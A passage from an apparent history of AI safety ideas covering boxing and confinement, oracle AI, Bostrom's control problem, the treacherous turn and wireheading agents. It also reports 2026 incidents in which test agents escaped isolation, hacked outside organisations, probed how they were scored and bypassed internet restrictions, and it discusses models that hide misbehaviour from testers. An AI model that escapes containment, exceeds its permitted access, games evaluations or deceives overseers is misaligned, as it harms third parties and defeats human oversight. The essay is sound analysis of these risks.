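Yampolskiy wanted machines with safe goals, but nobody knew how to build them. In the meantime he worked on confinement, also called containment or boxing, which means keeping an AI from exchanging information with the outside world without permission. The idea comes from computer security, where it first applied to ordinary software.

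### Lampson's problem

In the early 1970s many people shared large computers, and they often ran programs that somebody else had written. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives such a program his confidential data, as people now give their accounts to tax software. If the program does the job badly, he has the wrong results as evidence and can demand compensation, but if it secretly passes his data to the program's owner, he will probably never find out. Lampson wanted a way to run any program, however devious its author, without letting it leak data.

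Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson called this rule "quite impractical". Almost every program needs the operating system, which also serves other people's programs, so the customer has to trust at least the operating system. Its designers then have to find and block every path by which information could get out. These include what Lampson named covert channels, side effects of a program's work that nobody intended for communication. He doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every path in a system of even moderate complexity. He still thought that designers could probably block them, though this might take a lot of resources, and that a customer who could tolerate a small leak might settle for limiting its rate.

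Lampson's customer could safely read the program's results, because the worst that could happen was that a secret reached the program's owner. A superhuman machine might have no one outside to leak secrets to, and the danger would come from people reading its results and acting on them.

### Drexler's proposal and Vinge's doubts

The engineer K. Eric Drexler, best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, applied confinement to superhuman machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He thought such machines would be a threat, but that people could confine them with rules or physical barriers, study what they produced and use it safely. Vinge described this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

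Vinge thought confinement would not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Two years for the prisoner would be about one minute for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to get free within a few years of the prisoner's time.

The prisoner would have time to think but would also need information. If the masters read one message a day, the prisoner could spend more than 2,700 years composing each one, but would still learn about the masters only as fast as they replied. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He used this example to distinguish a faster mind from a better one, but it also suggests that speed alone might not be enough to escape.

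His objection to rules is harder to answer. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. The same objection applies to physical confinement, because even perfect confinement protects people only from the confined machine, and a competitor may be building an unconfined one.

### The AI-box role-plays

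Some people who argued with Yudkowsky were sure that nothing a superintelligence said could persuade them to let it out. From 2002 he invited volunteers to test this in an exchange of messages, in which he played a confined AI and the volunteer played its gatekeeper. According to Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the gatekeeper earned $10 for keeping him in, and Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five attempts.

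Yudkowsky did not publish the transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell why those three gatekeepers gave in. They may have heard something that would persuade a real guard, or something that works only in a game where releasing the AI harms nobody. With only five games, three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The volunteers were not a random sample of people, let alone of trained guards, and Yudkowsky played the AI every time.

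The games are evidence that some people who expect to hold out will not. Armstrong went further, arguing that a real machine should be much better at persuasion than Yudkowsky, since it would be like a committee of extremely clever and persuasive people working together at high speed. This is a reasonable guess about a superintelligence, but his argument depends mostly on that guess. Five conversations between humans gave people who doubted that such a machine was possible no reason to change their minds.

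### Chalmers's leakproof system

Chalmers suggested in 2010 that people should keep new AIs in simulated worlds until they understood how the AIs tended to behave. He called this a "leakproof singularity", but recognized that a completely leakproof system would be pointless. If nothing came out of the simulation, its builders could not learn whether the AIs were safe, and they would get no cures or inventions from them. If the builders looked inside, what they saw could influence them, and the system would no longer be leakproof.

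Yampolskiy replied in the same journal with *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). He defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless a "confinement authority" permits it. The two kinds of channel come from Lampson, who was concerned that a program might send data out. Yampolskiy's definition also covers information coming in.

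The permission clause meets Chalmers's objection, because it allows a confined machine to be of some use. But the authority then has to decide what it can safely let through, and the machine may understand its answers much better than the people who make that decision.

### Safe questions

Yampolskiy's solution was to ask the machine only safe questions. He and Fox explain that a question is safe if people have already fixed the possible answers and can check the machine's choice without its help. They give the example of a scientist with two possible cures for cancer. Exactly one will work, but she has no idea which, and she can develop and test either in three years.

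If she picks one at random, she is equally likely to find the cure after three years or after six, so her expected wait is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5 years. She waits three years if the machine tells her the truth and six if it lies. She cannot end up with a harmful cure that the machine designed, because she designed both herself.

The advantage grows with the number of candidates. Suppose she has ten cures to test, one at a time, and the machine tells her only which to try first. If that one fails, she tests the other nine in random order.

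| | Two candidates | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 4.5 years | 16.5 years |
| The machine names the right cure | 3 years | 3 years |
| The machine names a wrong cure | 6 years | 18 years |

A lie delays her by a year and a half on average, however many candidates she has. With ten candidates, a true answer saves her thirteen and a half years. She should therefore ask even a machine she strongly distrusts, as long as it has more than a one in ten chance of naming the right cure.

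Yampolskiy and Fox claim that the machine's answer can only speed up progress and "in no way change the outcome". This is too strong, because patients may die during any delay that a lie causes. A machine that answered many such questions could also influence which technologies people developed first. A single yes-or-no answer carries very little information, but twenty can encode any one of more than a million messages.

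More seriously, few valuable questions are safe in this sense. People would most want a superintelligence to find cures that nobody has thought of, but it would have to design them itself, so the scientist would lose her guarantee. Many other questions have fixed answers that people cannot check in time. A government might ask which of two economic policies would leave the country richer in fifty years, but it could not try one and then go back to try the other.

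Yampolskiy and Fox suggested that a panel of AI safety engineers should review each question before anyone put it to the machine. They did not think this would guarantee safety, but they expected it to reduce the risk while machines were less intelligent than people, and perhaps to help somewhat as the machines improved.

### The oracle

An oracle AI is a system that only answers questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with the name. In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published the longest early study of the idea, *Thinking inside the box*. Armstrong's companion paper covers much of the same material more briefly.

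Armstrong knew that a superintelligent oracle might persuade or trick people into releasing it, but he argued that imperfect precautions are still useful and that developers can combine several of them. He also argued that a safe oracle would be much easier to specify than a safe machine that acts on its own. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would each want to give an independent machine different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. A description of everything people value would be very long, and Armstrong thought that the shorter description of a safe oracle might make the problem easier by many orders of magnitude.

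The description is short in English but may be long in code. As Armstrong's paper shows, to tell an oracle to stay where it is, a programmer has to define what counts as the oracle. The definition would have to cover exact copies, slightly altered copies, different programs that behave the same way, and sets of programs that together do what the oracle would do. The groups in Armstrong's example might also agree completely on how an oracle should work and still fight over who got to question it.

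Armstrong sorted precautions by purpose. Some limit what the oracle can do or find out, and he thought developers probably knew how to do this already. Others are meant to detect misbehavior early, but he considered these too uncertain to rely on. He expected the most from work on the oracle's motivation. A complete solution to that problem would produce a Friendly AI, which would hardly need confining.

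He also described a conflict between teaching an oracle to be safe and checking that it is. Reinforcement learning makes the teaching easier, because nobody has to write down exactly what safety means, but it leaves a system whose motives are hard to inspect. An explicit utility function makes the oracle's aims easier to check, but somebody has to write the function first. Developers of language models have mostly chosen training, and they still have difficulty checking what their systems are aiming at.

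An oracle might not be as passive as it sounds. Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* sets out an argument that any intelligent system has to find the few correct beliefs among many wrong ones, which makes it an optimiser with correct beliefs as its goal. This alone does not mean the oracle will act outside its box. But if it can plan and cares about being right in the future, then by Omohundro's reasoning it has a reason to seek more computing power, which would help it answer more accurately.

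An honest oracle could do damage without leaving its box, because its answers affect the world. Suppose people ask it whether a bank will fail this year. If it predicts survival, the bank has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. If it predicts failure, depositors withdraw their money and the bank has a 99 per cent chance of failing. An oracle that aims only to be right will predict failure, because that prediction is more likely to come true. It obeys both of Armstrong's conditions, since it stays confined and its answer is accurate.

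### Karnofsky's tools

In his public review of 2012, Karnofsky argued that the Singularity Institute had overlooked a simpler kind of machine, which he called a tool. A tool works out the best action, as an agent does, but shows it to a person instead of carrying it out. His example was Google Maps, which displays a good route along with some alternatives and does nothing to stop the driver from ignoring them. He saw no reason why far more powerful software could not work the same way, explaining its calculations and leaving the decision to people. He thought such tools would probably come before agents and could then help people make agents safe.

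Yudkowsky replied on LessWrong a few weeks later. He disagreed that the institute had missed an obvious solution, and he considered a planning tool a kind of oracle, which the institute's researchers had already discussed. He argued that a driver can judge a route easily because nearly everything that matters about it fits on a map, but a plan to cure a disease or reform an economy could have far more consequences than anyone could read. The software would have to search an enormous number of plans, pick a few to display and select which of their effects to mention. To do this well, it would need a model of what people care about, which was the problem Friendly AI was supposed to solve.

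If the delivery robot in the vegetable garden were a route planner instead, it would recommend the short cut on a screen without showing the garden. A driver who knew the neighbourhood would see the problem and stay on the main road. Karnofsky's tool is therefore a real improvement when the plan is short and familiar, but it helps much less when the plan has ten thousand steps and nobody knows the neighbourhood.

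Later events supported each man on a different point. Language models reached the public mainly as programs that answer questions, and researchers use them in safety work, much as Karnofsky had hoped. But companies soon turned the same models into agents by connecting them to other software and letting them carry out whole tasks. They did so because customers would rather have the work done than read advice on how to do it. This is a mild example of Vinge's prediction that competition would favour unrestricted machines.

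### A stopgap, and then a place for tests

The people who studied confinement most closely did not expect it to last. Armstrong wrote that nobody could consider a superintelligence safe merely because it was in a box, though he thought an oracle strictly safer than a general AI. Yampolskiy and Fox called any such strategy "a stopgap measure". The abstract of *Leakproofing the Singularity* promises only that a more secure environment "might delay" harm while people benefit from the machine. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy thought long-term confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. (In 2021 Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, drew a still more pessimistic conclusion from the theory of what computers can calculate.)

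A two-year delay could be decisive if safety researchers are making progress. Otherwise it gains them nothing, and other developers may use the time to build unconfined machines.

By 2016 Yampolskiy was treating confinement less as a way to hold an AI permanently and more as a way to test it safely. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), which he wrote with James Babcock and János Kramár, starts from the expectation that careful developers will test a new AGI thoroughly before they use it. If the AGI is as intelligent as a person, the tests themselves may be dangerous, so developers need somewhere safe to run them. The three thought earlier proposals would burden a project too heavily for it to keep up with competitors. Containment for testing has to hold the machine only until the tests are over, which is a more modest aim than holding a superintelligence forever. But the tests have to be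 realistic to be worth running, so the machine needs something resembling the outside world to act on.

### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents reached real systems outside the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent here is a language model that can use software to carry out a task. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

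On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests since April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

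These incidents are poor evidence that the agents' goal was freedom. The July agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what their developers had asked of them. METR found that their main goal seemed to be understanding how the test was scored. That fits Bostrom's account of instrumental goals quite well, because an agent aiming for a high score has a reason to learn how the scoring works, whatever its other goals are.

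The incidents also don't show that a well-built container would have failed, since Anthropic described its own tests as misconfigured. So they are closer to Lampson's problem than to Yudkowsky's role-plays. But Yampolskiy and Fox had expected confinement to be useful until superhuman intelligence arrived, and these agents were far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine. A container can fail before then because the people who set it up make mistakes, which the early papers discussed much less than how intelligent the confined AI would be.

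Lampson had also warned that the victim of a leak may have no sign of it. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. For about a week, the people responsible for the agents did not know what the agents had done. Wiener had worried in 1960 that operators able to stop a machine might learn too late that they should.

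Tests in simulation give a better idea of how often an agent will exceed its task. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the British government's AI Security Institute tested the model with some of its safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates apply to one kind of test and not to ordinary use, but they suggest that a more capable model can be worse at staying within its limits.

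Containment now plays a supporting part in developers' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a two-part defence in which developers first try to train a model that does not aim to cause harm, then monitor it and limit its access in case the training has failed. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues expected developers to argue at first that their systems were too weak to do serious damage, and to rely on control measures as the systems grew stronger. For still more powerful systems, developers would have to show that the system itself was trustworthy. This temporary reliance on control is close to what Yampolskiy and Fox meant by a stopgap.

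Companies now sell agents that browse the web and run programs for their customers, and nothing confines them in Yampolskiy's sense. Strict isolation is mostly for tests and training. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and other work that let its most capable models use software tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), instead connected the pause to earlier incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

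## Surveys of the proposals and Bostrom's statement of the control problem, 2011 to 2014

By 2011 confinement was one of dozens of proposals for dealing with superintelligent machines, and most of the others existed only on forums, blogs and personal websites. Newcomers had no list of the proposals and could not easily find out which had already drawn serious objections. Yampolskiy reviewed them in a conference paper, and he and Sotala then wrote a much longer survey. In 2014 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* introduced the subject to a wide audience as "the control problem".

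### A superintelligence without common sense

Yampolskiy described what he called the Singularity Paradox, that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". His example was an order to "make all people happy". A person would think of health, money, love and entertainment. A machine might instead kill everyone, since nobody would then be unhappy, or operate on every human face to give it a permanent smile. It would choose whichever method took the least time or the fewest resources.

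More exact wording does not solve the problem, because each version has its own loophole. Suppose three people rate their happiness at 9, 6 and 3 out of 10, and a score below 5 counts as unhappy. A machine that minimises the number of unhappy people can kill the third person. A machine that maximises average happiness can do the same, because her death raises the average from 6 to 7.5. A machine that maximises total happiness would keep her alive, since her death would reduce the total from 18 to 15, but it could raise the total to 118 by adding a hundred people who each score 1.

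Yampolskiy noted that one could deny the paradox by arguing that a superintelligence by definition has at least as much common sense as an average person and will act accordingly. The definition supports the claim that it has common sense, but not that it will act on it. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine can know exactly what people meant and still pursue what they wrote, so there is no real paradox.

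He sorted the proposed solutions into five classes. One was prevention of development, which included bans on research and limits on hardware. Anthony Berglas, for instance, had suggested that governments stop the production of more powerful processors and destroy existing ones. Yampolskiy concluded that a ban "will not work", because it would have to be global, no world government exists to pass or enforce it, and a rogue scientist could break it anyway. This is awkward beside his companion paper on safety engineering, which called nearly all AGI research unethical and wanted to restrict it. Research can be both unethical and impossible to stop, but he did not explain how restrictions would succeed where a ban would fail. (He later came to support not building superintelligence at all.)

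He viewed restricted deployment, which covered confinement and oracles, more favourably. He compared it to prison, which makes society safer although some prisoners escape. He also favoured it because he expected other scientists to accept research on confinement, since related work on network security and encryption was well funded and easy to publish.

The third class, incorporation into society, would control machines through law, trade, religion or a human upbringing. Yampolskiy thought these ideas wrongly assumed that machines would care about what people care about. He repeated his objection about loopholes in laws and added that a good upbringing does not always work.

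He listed three proposals under self-monitoring: written rules, Friendly AI, and Armstrong's chain of AIs, in which each AI checks a slightly more intelligent one and people check the least intelligent. He expected rules to fail, and thought the chain replaced a very difficult problem with a harder one. Friendly AI seemed to him "very likely to work if implemented correctly", but nobody knew how to implement it. This is weak praise, because a machine that remains friendly is safe by definition.

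The remaining class, indirect solutions, was a mixture of nine ideas, including the hopes that machines would need us or that we would be lucky. The only one Yampolskiy took seriously was merging people with machines, through brain implants or by copying human minds into computers. He thought it feasible and likely to work, but feared that "in the process of defending humanity we might lose ours."

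### The survey

Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote a much broader survey, with Sotala doing most of the writing. MIRI published it in 2013 as an 82-page report with more than 250 references, and a shorter version appeared in the journal *Physica Scripta* at the end of 2014. The survey groups the proposals into things society could do, constraints imposed on a machine from outside, and ways of designing the machine itself.

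Sotala and Yampolskiy started with the proposal to do nothing. They argued that to justify ignoring the subject, a person would have to be confident of at least one of four things: that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that useful work is not yet possible, or that human extinction would not matter. They compared the risk to that of asteroids. If an asteroid threatens civilisation once in 100,000 years, the chance of such an impact in the next century is about 0.1 per cent, and people still think it worth studying how to prevent one. They considered AGI within a century much more likely than that. The comparison is a good reason to study the risk, but nobody in 2013 could describe an AGI as astronomers can describe an approaching asteroid.

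They used the example of horses to answer people who trusted in trade with machines. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, but engines had reduced the number to fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that every horse could have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. Trade with more capable machines could likewise benefit both sides and still leave people with too little to live on.

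The comparison with horses is a weaker reply to Hanson, who relied mainly on property rights, because horses owned nothing, while retired people live on what they own. But Sotala and Yampolskiy also argued that a machine could respect everybody's property rights and still talk people into a series of bad trades until they had almost nothing left.

They supported regulation but had doubts about it. A country can hide an AI project more easily than a nuclear weapons programme, and a country losing a race to AGI might attack its rival first. They also reported a suggestion by Goertzel and a co-author that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik" made the possibility obvious, when there might be too little time left to negotiate a treaty. They still wanted to try, because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They rejected a permanent ban because nobody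 had ever given up a comparable general-purpose technology for good.

The survey also considered merging with machines. Yudkowsky had argued that it is easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. By the same reasoning, engineers would build an AGI before they could upgrade a human mind. But a person who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one, which suggests that copied minds could come first. The survey left the question open, but it expected AGIs to overtake copied minds eventually in either case.

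Sotala and Yampolskiy were cautious about external constraints too. Cheap, ready-made confinement software might protect a team that built an AGI unexpectedly and was unprepared, but it might also lead a careless team to think it had done enough.

The internal designs in the survey included "motivational weaknesses", which make a machine easier to control without improving its values. One example, from Carl Shulman, is a goal that is easy to satisfy. Suppose a machine's utility runs from 0 to 1 and people can give it 0.99 for cooperating. If it rebels, it gets 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so rebellion is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 99 per cent. A machine whose utility is its share of the world's resources is much more dangerous. If cooperation gives it 1 per cent of them and victory gives it everything, rebellion is worthwhile whenever its chance of winning is above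 1 per cent. The survey notes a drawback of rewarding cooperation in this way. If the machine loses its reward when people suspect misbehaviour, it has a reason to hide whatever might look suspicious.

The time available affects nearly all the proposals. According to the survey, progress can look slow and then speed up suddenly as machines take over the work of improving AI. Suppose an improvement takes people 100 days. If machines can do half the work almost instantly, it takes 50 days. If they can do all but one day's work, it takes one day, fifty times faster than with half the work automated. The survey's figure is ninety-nine times faster, which fits a comparison with the original 100 days. Teaching machines gradually or integrating them into society might be possible during the slow period but impossible soon afterwards.

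For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation, merging with machines, confinement, oracle AI and motivational weaknesses. They admitted that the last three would help only careful developers and would not stop others from building unsafe machines. For the long term they favoured value learning, in which a machine finds out what people value, because they thought human values too complicated to write down. Their second choice was a machine with a human-like mind, which might be easier to build but less reliable, since people often abuse power and a small brain injury can greatly change how someone behaves.

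### Bostrom's control problem

*Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014, too late for the survey to take proper account of it. Bostrom approached the control problem through what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another to carry out its wishes. *Superintelligence 13*, a summary for an online reading group, explains that he distinguished two cases. In the first, the sponsor of an AI project has to get its developers to do what the sponsor wants, a familiar difficulty with any employee. In the second, the developers have to get their machine to do what they want.

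Bostrom argued that watching a superintelligence for a trial period, as an employer does with a new employee, would not be enough, because the machine might cooperate only while it needed to. He had raised this case in 2012, and now called the moment when the machine stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". People might see for years that smarter machines cause fewer accidents and reasonably conclude that greater intelligence makes machines safer. This could be true up to some level of intelligence and disastrously wrong above it.

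Good behaviour in tests may not be reassuring. Suppose developers believe a new machine has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe and clumsy, and a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe and hiding it. A clumsy machine fails one test in ten, while a safe machine and a hiding one always pass. After 50 passes in a row, the developers can practically rule out clumsiness. The probability that the machine is safe has risen to about 86 per cent, but the probability that it is unsafe and hiding it has also risen, to about 14 per cent.

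This argument depends largely on the assumption that a deceptive machine always passes its tests. The machine would have to learn to lie well without anyone catching its earlier, clumsier attempts. If machines improve gradually, some early versions should try to deceive people and fail, which would warn their developers. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, a model misbehaved much less often when it stated that it was being tested. This is some evidence for Bostrom's view that tests can mislead, though the researchers noticed the difference.

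Bostrom also gave the failure in Yampolskiy's example a name, perverse instantiation, which means achieving a goal in a way that fits the programmers' definition but defeats their purpose. He accepted that the machine might understand what they had intended, so his explanation, unlike the Singularity Paradox, does not require a superintelligence to be stupid.

He divided the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what a machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Capability control includes confinement, rewards for good behaviour, deliberate limits on the machine's intelligence or information, and automatic checks that shut it down when something looks wrong. Motivation selection has four main forms:

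- Direct specification gives the machine explicit rules or goals.
- Domesticity gives it modest ambitions, so that it has little reason to affect the wider world.
- Indirect normativity tells it how to work out what it should value, as in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.
- Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, and makes it more intelligent.

John Danaher, who blogged about the book chapter by chapter, points out in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) that developers would be creating the precursor to a superintelligence rather than the superintelligence itself. This makes motivation selection hard to time. An early machine may be too simple to understand human values, and a later one may understand them perfectly but resist a change to its goals. Bostrom still thought developers would have to solve this problem eventually, because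 capability control was at best temporary.

### How the three schemes compare

| Proposal | Yampolskiy, 2012 | Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013–2015 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning AGI | Prevention: will not work | Societal: not viable | Outside his two groups of methods |
| Law and trade | Incorporation into society: sceptical | Societal: requires safe machines first | Mostly capability control, through incentives |
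| Confinement | Restricted deployment: may buy time | External constraint: a first line of defence | Capability control: temporary |
| Oracle AI | Restricted deployment: may buy time | Internal design: a stepping stone | A type of machine that may need both kinds of control |
| Written rules | Self-monitoring: unlikely to work | Internal design: Asimov's laws not viable | Motivation selection: very hard to get right |
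| Machines that work out human values | Self-monitoring: promising, but nobody knows how | Internal design: the best long-term hope | Motivation selection: promising |
| Merging with or enhancing human minds | Indirect: likely to work, at a high price | Societal: may buy time | Motivation selection, through augmentation |

All three schemes treat confinement as a way to gain time and lasting safety as depending mainly on the machine's goals. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be, because Yampolskiy worked on two of the schemes and the survey drew heavily on a paper about oracles that Bostrom wrote with Armstrong and Sandberg.

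The schemes differ most over oracles. Yampolskiy classed an oracle with confined machines because people restrict how they use it, while the survey treated answering questions as part of an oracle's design. *Superintelligence 15* explains that Bostrom considered oracles one of several "castes" of AI, along with genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle could be a simple tool or an agent that can act only by answering, and developers might constrain its motives, its capabilities or both. Bostrom's treatment is the most useful of the three because the word "oracle" describes what a machine does without specifying why it does it.

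Bostrom's division also makes it easier to see how a proposal could fail. A limit on capability fails if the machine finds a way past it, and motivation selection fails if the machine ends up with the wrong goal. But the two groups cover only what developers can do to their own machine. Bostrom discussed competition and cooperation between projects elsewhere in the book, whereas the survey included them alongside the technical proposals, which would have made it more helpful to a government deciding what to do.

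### The reception of *Superintelligence*

The book reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books in August 2014. Elon Musk recommended it that month and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates recommended it the following year. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) credits Bostrom's institute with bringing the subject of superintelligent AI to best-seller lists, serious academic study and the United Nations. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, called the book a "seminal contribution" and complained that people often misrepresented its ideas.

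One critic who faced this charge was Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who had spent much of his career working on how to give computers common sense. In *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, Davis (2015) objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity with no upper limit and assumed that enough of it would bring "virtual omnipotence". He also disputed that ethical behaviour was an especially difficult problem for AI research.

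Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, in which he argued that these claims were stronger than anything Bostrom had written. For example, Bostrom had never called it easy to build a generally intelligent machine or described intelligence as infinite. But *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, found that Davis had not significantly misrepresented Bostrom.

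Bensinger's correction matters because Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that could get its way when people resisted, not an omnipotent one. Davis still had a point, because intelligence alone does not guarantee even that ability. The machine would also need equipment, money or people willing to help it, and how easily it could get them depends as much on the world around it as on its intelligence.

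On ethics, Davis suggested that developers choose some admirable dead people, whom the machine could not influence, and instruct it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He meant this only as a minimum standard that would rule out exterminating or enslaving humanity. No program in 2014 could have applied it. Language models can now give reasonable answers about what a well-known historical figure would have thought of a plan, so Davis was right that this kind of understanding would come with general progress in AI. But Yampolskiy and Fox's swindler also knows what his victims would disapprove of. Davis's instruction works only if the machine is motivated to follow it, which is what motivation selection is supposed to ensure.

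In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Davis still disagreed with Bostrom about how much power intelligence brings and how hard it would be to encode safe ethical principles. He also questioned how hard it is to design a system that people can turn off.

In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's own institute, later questioned the picture of a "brain in a box", a single system that becomes generally intelligent quite suddenly in a world otherwise much like ours. He thought that smoother progress would give people more chances to notice and correct problems. AI has so far developed more as he described, with several companies releasing a long series of improving systems. Gradual progress weakens the case for a surprise but does not rule out a treacherous turn, because machines might still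 learn to deceive faster than people learn to check them, as Yampolskiy and Fox had warned.

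## The first formal problems: wireheading, value learning, self-trust and shutdown, 2011 to 2015

Bostrom hoped that developers could choose a machine's motives, but in 2014 nobody could write down a safe motive exactly. A few researchers had been trying since 2011. They worked out mathematically what an idealised agent would do if given a goal that sounded reasonable, and usually found that it would do something they did not want.

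### AIXI

Most of this work starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in a book in 2005. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward. It does not know what world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives each program q a weight of 2^−|q|, where |q| is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so AIXI favours simple explanations. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over a fixed number of future steps.

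No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is useful as a limiting case. If even AIXI does the wrong thing when given a certain goal, making a real machine more intelligent will not fix the problem.

Researchers changed the goal by changing one part of the mathematics. In a slightly simplified form, the general agent works like this:

V(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) × V(hao)

V(h) = w × u(h) + maxₐ V(ha)

Here h is the history of actions and observations so far, a is an action and o is an observation. V is the value of being in a situation, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to observing o if it takes action a after history h. Σₒ sums over every possible observation. In the second line, u(h) is the utility of the history, w is a weight that depends on how far in the future that utility comes, and maxₐ takes the value of the best next action. For AIXI, u(h) is the latest reward.

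### The delusion box

Wireheading is when an agent tampers with its own reward or observations instead of doing its task. For example, a robot that earns a reward whenever a counter records a delivered parcel could tamper with the counter without delivering any parcels. The name comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through a wire.

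In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use a "delusion box". This device lets an agent replace any observation with one of its choosing before receiving it.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximises its reward, and the box can set the reward permanently to 1, the maximum. Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 from doing its task without using the box, and let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P. Not using it gives at most 0.6P + (1 − P), even if the agent would receive the full reward in a world without the box. Using the box is therefore better once P is above 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71. An agent that explores enough will raise P above this threshold and then use the box.

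The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and using the box to forge the evidence takes three, the agent will forge it even if it gives the box only a 1 in 100 chance of working. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, so it sets the box to produce monotonous observations that it can predict every time.

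Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations it did not expect, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that it was the only one of the four to behave as designed. But it would serve people poorly, since its goal gives it no reason to avoid experiments that hurt them.

They called these results statements and arguments instead of theorems and proofs, and the argument about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly applies only to a version that already knows its environment. The lack of formal proofs matters little for the argument about reward, because the reasoning is simple.

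The second half of the paper suggests that a wireheading machine might not be harmless. Ring and Orseau let the environment read and change the agent's program. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact. The box already gives it the maximum reward, so it can lose reward only if its program is changed. The agent therefore has the drive to self-preservation that Omohundro described, although its designers wanted something else.

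### Utility that depends on a model of the world

Hibbard noted that three papers at the 2011 AGI conference had used this mathematics of rational agents, two of them by Orseau and Ring. He thought wireheading occurred simply because all the agents that used the box had utility functions defined by what they observed. People can also care about things they are not observing. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard wrote that he cared about his dogs' happiness and believed they were resting in the kitchen, although he could neither see nor hear them. He was judging their welfare by his model of the world, and a device that showed him pictures of happy dogs would not make the dogs happier.

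His agent therefore works in two stages. It first learns a model of its environment, which he called q, from its actions and observations. Then it computes utility from the state of the world in that model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible sequence of hidden states of the world, and P(z | h, q) is its probability given the agent's history and model. The function u_q(h, z) is the utility if that sequence is the true one. A parcel robot built this way would count the parcels that had probably reached their destinations. If it changed the counter from 0 to 10, it would infer from its model that the parcels had not moved, so it would expect no utility from the change.

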